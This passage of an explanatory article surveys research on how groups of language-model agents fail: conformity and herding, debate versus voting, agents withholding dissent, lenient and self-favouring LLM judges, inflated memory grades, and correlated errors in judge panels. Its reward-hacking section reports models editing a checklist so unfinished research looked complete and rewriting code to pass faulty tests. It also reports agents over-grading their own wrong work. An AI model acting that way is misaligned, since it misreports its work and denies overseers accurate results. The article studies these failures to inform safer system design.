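| Other group, with step-by-step reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

Models followed a wrong majority more often when it came from their own group and less often when it came from the other group. The drop for the other group did not come from checking the answer. It was largest when the groups were arbitrary colours, where conformity fell to 4.2%, even though colour has no bearing on who is right. The exception was a majority of humans, which models followed 11.8% of the time, about as often as an unlabelled majority.

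The most surprising results concern allies. In Asch's experiments of the 1950s, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity among human participants from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. One possible explanation is that the ally ties the correct answer to the other group, whose answers the models tend to avoid. This would also fit the finding that an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity to a majority from the other group.

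Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, bringing it to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. The last effect remained, but it helps the model.

Credentials had a larger effect than group membership. A wrong majority labelled "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, and one labelled as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Reliable sources deserve more weight, but a safety label is weak evidence that someone can solve a logic puzzle, and nobody in the experiment had earned it. (Trust that agents build from track records raises separate problems.)

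### A song market with 168,480 agents

The experimenters in these tests wrote the majority's answers, but in a running system the majority forms from the agents' own choices, as in the cascade of invoice agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this process in large populations. Its design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people could download songs by unknown bands, and only some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song.

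Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know a song's popularity from its training data, and presented only titles and lyrics. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read the 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

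For each of 13 models, the experimenters ran 17 separate populations, which they call worlds:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order without counts.
- Eight worlds with weak influence had 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles in random order.
- Eight worlds with strong influence had 720 agents each, who saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

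This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. All agents in a world ran on the same model, and all counts began at zero.

The first of the two main measures is divergence, which compares each song's share of the recommendations in an influenced world, p(i), with its share in the independent world, p₀(i):

divergence = Σ p(i) ln( p(i) / p₀(i) )

It is zero when the shares match. If two songs each have half the recommendations in the independent world and influence changes the split to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. (To avoid dividing by zero, the experimenters added half a recommendation to every song.)

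The second measure, unpredictability, compares the influenced worlds with each other. It is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over the 48 songs. If influence pushed every world towards the same songs, divergence would be high and unpredictability low. High unpredictability means that the winners depend on who happened to choose what first.

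That accident can turn a random error into a systematic one. An operator who runs only one population would see hundreds of agents favouring the same song and could mistake this for a reliable preference. Adding more agents to that population would not expose the mistake, but running it several times from scratch would show that the favourite changes.

Divergence and unpredictability both rose with influence for all 13 models. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that answered without extended reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's divergence was more than eight times as high as the human figure. Models without extended reasoning were more than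 twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how much early choices mattered by correlating each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. They compared this with the correlation between the song's shares in the influenced and independent worlds, which measures how well popularity reflects the song's appeal to that model. The table gives both correlations under strong influence.

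| Population | First 30 and later choices | Influenced and independent worlds |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.93 | 0.34 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and the songs' own appeal hardly mattered. The GPT-5 figures are harder to interpret because agents running on the same model have largely similar tastes, so 30 of them would predict the rest fairly well even without influence. A comparison with the first 30 agents of the independent world would show how much shared taste contributes, but Hashemi and colleagues do not report one.

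A cascade can correct itself if later agents return to the better songs. The test for this splits each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and correlates each half with the ranking in the independent world. Among people, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, with an increase in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among the models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. The best models may have shown little correction partly because they never strayed far from the independent ranking. The models might also have corrected themselves in longer runs.

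The comparison with people is rough because the human data came from a different task. People listened to real songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, and under weak influence they saw a grid instead of a list. The multiples of nine and four therefore can't be attributed to the difference between people and models alone. The comparisons among models are more reliable because every model had the same songs and instructions. Models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less, so the latest models may herd less than these did.

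Recommending a popular song was not always a mistake, since taste has no right answer and a high count can be evidence of quality. But agents with the same model and the same lyrics have little to learn from one another's choices, and much of each count reflected earlier counts. It is also unclear whether agents in the strong-influence worlds responded to the counts or to the order of the list. Most models picked songs about equally from all positions when the order was random, which suggests that the counts mattered more. Listing the least popular songs first would settle this.

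An engineer can look for this weakness without running thousands of agents. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. A single agent's responses to different numbers of sharers were enough to predict whether a post would spread through a network. Predictions that ignored those numbers failed, so testing an agent with no social information in its context would miss the problem.

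### Does discussion improve on a vote?

Agents that discuss a question can show each other their arguments, which a count leaves out. Multi-agent debate is meant to improve answers this way. Several agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. But a debate usually ends with a vote, and voting alone would correct some errors. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of debate from that of voting by comparing a vote on the five agents' first answers with a vote after debate. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions for two small open models.

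| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds of debate, then vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting on first answers did best on average, and longer debates did worse. The loss was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% with a plain vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. Debate did slightly better on some other sets, such as medical questions. The two methods were about equal for a larger Qwen model.

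Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat each answer they read as one more vote. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones. The agent reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds a ball for each. On average, it adds three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so 9 of the 15 balls are for the right answer, which is still 60%. Debate can make individual agents more or less accurate, but it does not raise their average accuracy. It also makes their answers more alike, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors. The model ignores the content of the arguments, so it does not describe agents that can recognise a good proof.

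If debate moves agents neither toward nor away from correct answers on average, a rule that protects correct answers should improve it. Choi and colleagues tried two rules based on the previous round's majority. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved debate, but the best average accuracy they reached with Qwen2.5-7B was 76.3%, just below the plain vote. Locking in every correct answer raised the average to 83% after five rounds, but this requires knowing the answers in advance.

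Voting has its own limit, because it can't combine facts that different agents hold. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, used tasks in which each agent had some of the clues and only the combined clues revealed the answer. A few agents had enough evidence to solve the task alone, so the initial majority could be wrong while a minority was right. In every round, each agent made a public statement and also answered the same question in a separate query, which the prompt described as private. This allowed the experimenters to estimate three rates:

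- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate, a, is how often an agent that does so also gives the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often agents that meet dissent switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

When nearly everyone is wrong, their mathematical model multiplies the correct minority in each round by

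1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which happens when c is below the critical value c* = γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, c* is 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of their dissent, the minority grows by 27% each round, and if they withhold 80%, it shrinks by 28%.

In experiments with nine models, the gain from discussion fell as withholding rose above the critical value. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. To test whether withholding was the cause, the experimenters controlled it in four models. The gain almost disappeared when every dissenting agent had to state the majority's answer. Making agents always state their private answer increased the gain only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so telling them to state their private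 answers would achieve little.

Switching off extended reasoning increased the gain from discussion, yet reasoning models conformed less in the song experiment and the tests with group labels. Differences between the tasks probably explain this apparent contradiction. A model that can work out a science question alone can use extra reasoning to defend a correct answer. In the tasks with divided clues, most agents had too little evidence, and reasoning made them more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well as publicly. Reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that did not.

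### Collecting answers before discussion

Soffer and colleagues recommend asking agents for independent judgements before they see what others think. The plain vote that Choi and colleagues ran directly tested this advice, and did better than debate when every agent had the same question and the same information. But voting only removes errors that differ between agents. Copies of one model, or a panel of similar judges, can all make the same mistake without talking to each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore list shared weaknesses and conformity as separate ways for a group of agents to fail.

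Agents' first answers do not stay independent for long once discussion begins. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents with different personas discuss contested topics for ten rounds, using three small open models. They paired each group with a control run in which the same agents began with the same statements but then reread only their own. The variance in agents' opinions fell by an average of 44% in the control runs, so a study without this control would have overstated the effect of discussion. Still, the groups ended with less variance than the controls in 98 of 108 runs. The groups did not settle on a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that still held a view ended on the same side.

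Fadel and colleagues then tried three remedies. In the first, agents wrote a private reply before their public one, which the software used to decide how much each agent should rely on its own view. The second removed names, merged near-identical arguments and accepted a change of opinion only if it held when the agent read the two sides in the opposite order. The third asked agents to reason from their own role. In most runs, each remedy preserved more variance than ordinary discussion, but mostly they delayed the collapse by about one round.

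Making agents more stubborn is not a full solution, because they also need to accept corrections. According to Hashemi and colleagues' summary, Hussain and Nielbo compared remedies for conformity across 23 models and found that those that made models more resistant to wrong peers generally also made them less open to correct ones.

Agents can avoid part of this conflict by sharing their evidence instead of only their conclusions. If each invoice agent passed on its test result along with its choice, the third agent would still choose A because the two earlier tests favoured it, but the fourth would see the third agent's contrary result. The choices could then change as more results came in, and the hundredth agent would decide on a hundred tests instead of two.

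## What happens when an agent's memories are scored by a model instead of by the truth?

Agents can share test results only if they have a test to run. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a deployed agent usually has to write to its memory before anyone knows how well the work turned out. When the invoice agent's tool returns "sent", this shows that an invoice went out, but not that the amount was right. A customer may report a mistake three weeks later, and by then the agent may have read its record of the episode many times.

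The software therefore stores a substitute for the true score, either the agent's grade of its own work (a self-grade) or a grade from a second language model acting as a judge. Human review of thousands of cases takes too much time and money, as Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. But a model's errors tend to go in the same direction, and when its grades are stored, those errors affect later decisions. All three agents that Xiong and colleagues tested did worse when a model chose which runs to keep than when the choice was based on an answer key.

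### How single judges lean

Leniency matters most for memory, because a lenient grader records failures as successes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard programming tasks. A second copy of each model then read that model's solutions and estimated the chance that each was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | How often a correct solution got a higher estimate than a wrong one |
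|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column matters more for memory than the inflated averages, because a grader that added the same 40 points to every score would still leave the records in the right order. These reviewers could hardly tell correct solutions from wrong ones, as their results were close to the 50% that guessing would give. They could read the code but not run it, so the figures show how reliable a model's judgment is without a test.

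Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for correct and wrong solutions (11 and 12 points), which didn't help to tell them apart. The other two models' estimates fell further for wrong solutions, although with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found similar overconfidence in eight models that ran embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Even after a task had ended, the models generally overestimated how much of it they had completed.

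Judges may also favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places above the average rank that the other seven gave it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and showing the models' names with the answers reduced it only slightly.

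This gap could come from beliefs that the answering model and the judge share. It can't come from the quality of the answers, because every judge ranked the same text. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then approve the recommendation. For a memory store, that would be worse than a preference for familiar phrasing, because the grader would approve the mistakes it tends to make.

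*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, while 9 were biased against them. Familiar wording does not fully explain self-preference where it exists. On coding tasks, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found it among outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge.

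Some older warnings about judges no longer apply to the newest models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models which of two answers was better, and counted how many more verdicts changed when the answers swapped places than when the question was simply repeated. The excess was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for each of five judges from 2026. It was still between 8 and 24 for eight cheaper judging models, which return a probability instead of text. Order matters little for memory anyway when the grader scores one episode at a time.

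The effect of length on model judges has partly reversed. Padding the worse answer with extra words lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 72%. The 2026 judges penalised padding instead, so padding the better answer lowered their typical accuracy from 97% to 85%. Longer answers can still do well if they contain more content. In Ansari and colleagues' medical data, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, and the five models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) reliably preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

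Emotional tone had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The drop may overstate the bias, because both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, and the emotional rewriting may have made the better answer less clear.

### How an inflated score gains influence

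Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what happens after the software has stored such grades. They treat the stored score Q as the true value U, which is 1 for a correct episode and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bias b:

Q = U + b

Graders pass some wrong episodes, so the scores of wrong episodes are biased upward on average. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the method of checking differed between them. The problem can be much worse on hard questions. In one set of 300 answers, Haiku marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were.

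The influence of record i on later decisions is the product of its chance of retrieval, π(i), and the trust τ that the agent places in a record with that score:

influence(i) = π(i) · τ(Qᵢ)

An inflated score can act through either factor. If the software favours high-scoring records, it acts through retrieval:

π(i) = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T)

A lower temperature T makes the software favour high scores more strongly. Suppose a store holds 20 wrong and 80 right records and T is 0.5. With true scores, each wrong record has a weight of e⁰ = 1 and each right one a weight of e² = 7.39, so wrong records make up 20/(20 + 591) = 3.3% of retrievals. If the grader gives every wrong record 0.8 instead of 0, each one's weight rises to e^1.6 = 4.95, and their share rises to 99/(99 + 591) = 14.4%.

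With W wrong and R right records, inflation multiplies the wrong records' share by

A = e^(b/T) · (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

This is 4.4 in the example, and it can never exceed e^(b/T), here 4.95.

The factor compares inflated scores with true scores, which a deployed agent doesn't have. If the software ignored scores, wrong records would make up 20% of retrievals, so even the inflated scores are better than none in this example. Using scores is worse than ignoring them only if wrong records tend to outscore right ones. That may have happened in a small set of 50 factual memories, where a right record outranked a wrong one about 41% of the time.

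At T = 0.1, inflation multiplies the wrong records' share by about 2,900, but the share is still only 3.3% because it would be almost zero with true scores. With pass-or-fail grades, a lower temperature cannot separate the wrong records that pass from the right ones, because they have the same score. If a grader passes 15 of the 20 wrong records and all 80 right ones, wrong records make up 16% of those with the top score.

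If the software retrieves records by similarity alone, inflated scores do not affect which records the agent reads. They can still affect how it uses them if it sees each record's grade, because it may rely more on records marked as correct. Suppose the agent reads 80 correct records and 20 wrong ones, and gives a record marked as correct three times the weight of one marked as wrong. With accurate marks, the wrong records have 20/(20 + 240) = 7.7% of the influence. If the grader marks them all as correct, their share rises to 60/(60 + 240) = 20%, even though the software retrieves the same records. Hiding the grades would prevent this, but the agent would also lose the warnings on episodes that the grader had correctly marked as failures.

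### A test on database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues tested the effect of trust on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that a model must turn into database queries. For each question, their agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, read them with their grades, wrote a query, graded it correct or wrong, and stored the result. The grader passed 90% of the correct queries but also 76% of the wrong ones. About 46% of queries were wrong, so these rates imply that about 42% of the memories marked correct were wrong, which matches what the experimenters found.

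When all four retrieved memories were wrong but marked as correct, the agent failed on 61% of questions, compared with 32% when none were. The failure rate rose for easy, moderate and hard questions alike. Asadolahi and colleagues attribute the rise to misplaced trust, but experience-following could produce the same pattern in an agent that never saw a grade.

Their correction method, LUCID, gives better evidence because it changes only the grades. It marks a memory as wrong if the query shows one of three signs of trouble:

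- It fails, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It searches for a name or other text that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another record.

None of these signs requires knowing the right answer. About 90% of the memories that LUCID flagged were wrong, but it missed many other wrong ones. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly in two runs with different question orders.

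| Version of the agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with correction | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The agent still did better with self-graded memory than with no memory, by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. Correcting the inflated grades added another 2.9 points, or about 44 questions.

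The correction helped in both runs, but by 1.9 points in one and 3.9 in the other, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment also lacks a comparison with an agent that reads the same memories without grades, and with an agent that has no memory but retries a query when it fails or returns nothing. Retrying alone might achieve some of the same gain more simply.

### What makes a checker useful

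Lowering every score by the same amount would not have helped, because it leaves the order of the records unchanged. A correction needs information about individual records. Asadolahi and colleagues model it as moving each stored score part of the way, α, towards a checker's score V:

new score = Q − α(Q − V)

The checker makes errors too. Its error, V − U, consists of a part that repeats the original bias and an unrelated part:

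V − U = βb + η

If β is 0, the checker's errors have nothing to do with the original bias. If β is 1, they repeat it in full. With the best choice of α, the share of the variation in bias that the correction removes is

(1 − β)² Var(b) / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η))

If the variance of η is a quarter of the variance of b, the correction removes 80% of the variation when β is 0, 50% when β is 0.5 (the checker repeats half the bias), and only 4% when β is 0.9. By Asadolahi and colleagues' own formula, then, a checker that repeats part of the bias can still be useful, although they call unrelated errors a necessary condition.

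A stronger judge may still share the agent's errors because it has learned from much the same texts. If both have learned the same popular misconception, the judge will approve the agent's mistake. Running the code gives evidence from outside the models, since a query that names a missing column fails even if every model rates it as correct.

The experimenters tried several checkers on the 300 answers from Haiku. The self-grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth, and the last column shows how far each checker's correction raised that correlation.

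| Checker | Checker's score and truth | Checker's errors and original bias | Corrected score and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, asked the question again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Looking up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the model judges, but its errors overlapped with Haiku's, and it improved the scores only a little. Combining the judges into a panel did not help. Looking up evidence worked far better, though for factual questions this is close to having an answer key. No checker in the test was both highly accurate and prone to Haiku's errors, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from accuracy and how much from the checker's errors being independent of Haiku's.

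A checker that flags only some of the wrong records can still be worth using. Let g be the average gain from demoting a wrong record and h the average loss from demoting a right one. Demotion helps if the share of flagged records that are wrong exceeds h/(g + h). This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and LUCID's 90% is well above that. Such checks can still miss wrong records, because a query can run without errors but answer a different question from the one the user asked.

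### When users reward the wrong answer

User feedback comes from outside the model, but it can have its own bias. People may like a quick fix and dislike a cautious answer that slows them down. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, simulated such a user with a language model that praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient answers.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 went through three rounds of related requests. Some requests were for advice on subjects such as health or money, and others were for actions such as sending e-mails. After each round, the software stored the model's response and, in half of the runs, the user's feedback. The memory stores contained misleading records from the start, so the effect of feedback is the difference between the runs with and without it. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses.

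| Task and condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Actions, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Actions, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

By the third round, biased feedback had raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 10 percentage points for advice and 6 for actions. The effect on advice was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 55% to 80%) and GPT-5 (from 59% to 78%). Six of the other seven models already gave unsafe advice in 77–92% of cases without feedback, so their rates had less room to rise.

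The rise from round to round for actions probably happened because the later requests were harder to handle safely, not because the memory grew steadily worse. Two of the models also attempted the same requests without any memory, and their rate of unsafe responses rose just as much, from about 78% to 89%. The experiment had no condition with neutral or accurate feedback and no real users, so it shows that biased feedback can make an agent less safe but not how often this happens.

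### Raising the score without doing the task

Feedback can lead a model towards a high score instead of good work, even without any training. Researchers described this problem, called in-context reward hacking, before these studies of memory, and *COBALT* (2026) credits the idea to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues and others. A model that repeatedly revises its work exploits gaps or errors in the feedback. According to Asadolahi and colleagues' summary of one of these early studies, a model that grades its own work can raise its grade without improving the work. A memory store makes the problem last longer, because the inflated grade remains after the conversation has ended.

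*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated feedback can change a model's behaviour. In one task, a model could earn a high score only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it edited the checklist in 2% of runs when it could see its low score, reflect on how to improve and try again in the same context. For other models, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%. The experiment shows what models can discover through feedback, but it doesn't measure how often they cheat in ordinary work, because an honest attempt could not earn a high score.

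A proxy score can mislead even if the model never revises its work. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied systems that generate several answers and keep the one an imperfect grader scores highest. As selection becomes stronger, the true quality of the chosen answers rises and then falls, because the system increasingly picks answers that the grader overrates. Software that retrieves only the top-scoring memories faces a similar risk if some incorrect records score higher than correct ones.

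More recent models still have this problem. When *COBALT* gave them faulty test cases as feedback on their code and let them change only the code, even the latest models often changed it to fit the wrong tests. Running the code therefore protects a memory store only as far as the tests are correct, and an agent that writes its own tests may repeat the same misunderstanding in both the code and the tests.

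## Why can a panel of judges or a mix of rewards keep a shared error?

An operator who distrusts a single judge can ask several and take the majority verdict, or combine the judge's score with other signals such as user ratings. Both methods rely on errors cancelling out, so an error remains if every judge makes it or if no other signal offsets it.

### The jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, when all members have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that the chance of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, nine independent judges who are each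 right 68% of the time would together be right 87% of the time.

Judges can fail the independence condition without reading one another's verdicts. If the invoice tool returns "sent" for an invoice with the wrong amount, nine judges who separately read the same misleading log may all pass the run. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared working conditions as common causes of dependence. Agents that influence each other before voting are even less independent.

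A later theorem allows for misleading evidence. Suppose the log is clear in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. Each judge is right 90% of the time when the log is clear, but only 10% of the time when it is misleading. Even if the judges err independently within each kind of case, a single judge is right in 74% of all cases, a majority of three in 78.3% and a majority of nine in 79.9%. No panel of these judges, however large, can exceed 80%, because the log is clear in only 80% of cases.

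### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlated errors make a panel's average verdict less stable. If each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the average of their errors has variance

(σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, a formula that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s:

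effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation φ of 0.391 provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes, while five provide 1.95. As the number of judges k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, here 2.56, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

The formula covers judges only in pairs, which is not enough to predict how a majority will vote. Suppose that three judges are each wrong in half of all cases. In panel A, all three are wrong in a quarter of the cases, and exactly one is wrong in each of the rest, with each judge wrong alone equally often. In panel B, nobody is wrong in a quarter of the cases, and exactly two are wrong in each of the rest, with each pair wrong equally often. The correlation between any two judges' errors is zero in both panels, yet the majority is right 75% of the time in panel A and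 25% in panel B.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. That is about two and a half times the share predicted by a statistical model based on the models' pairwise correlations.

### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a pair of observations. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items with 100 human labels per item, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also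 used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

Kohli estimated what independent voting would achieve by measuring how often each judge gave each label, separately for easy, medium and hard items, and then simulating independent votes at those rates.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
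| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent voting | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall of the panel, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, where it led by two items in a thousand and an arbitrary rule decided 11 tied votes. On the other datasets, it scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below the best judge.

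All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. An operator who stores an agent's run as a success whenever a panel approves it unanimously would therefore record far more failures as successes than the jury theorem suggests.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature barely affected the number of effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

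Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones made more correlated errors. An operator who picks the strongest model from each company may therefore get judges that fail on the same cases.

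### Can better weights recover the loss?

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight. Kohli tried three alternatives. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI score by 0.2 points and left the other scores unchanged. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, raised the AlphaNLI score by 0.8 points, closing 11% of the shortfall, but lowered the MNLI score by 1.3. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised the RewardBench score by 1.4 points and lowered the AlphaNLI score by 2.5.

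Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is stronger than the results support. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weighting by accuracy came close to an equal vote. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and by the table's figures it would have closed between a third and almost half of the shortfall on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench.

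It is hard to know which judge is the most accurate. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, but Kohli could identify them only because the correct labels were available. Choosing the best judge on the same items used to measure its accuracy also slightly overstates that accuracy. The operator of a deployed agent would first have to label a sample of cases, and a small sample may not reveal a lead of two or three points.

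### Contested labels and newer judges

The correct label in Kohli's main datasets is the most common human opinion, and on some items people were sharply divided. This affects the measured correlation between the judges' errors as well as their accuracy. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random noise in the reference answers looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If 49 people choose one label and 47 choose another, and all nine judges choose the second, all nine count as wrong.

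Contested labels probably explain some of the measured correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people agreed with the panel's answer. But contested labels cannot explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and it was worth even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

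*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions with definite answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

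Most of Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement on the same three human-labelled tasks with 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, this larger and mostly newer panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes on the three tasks.

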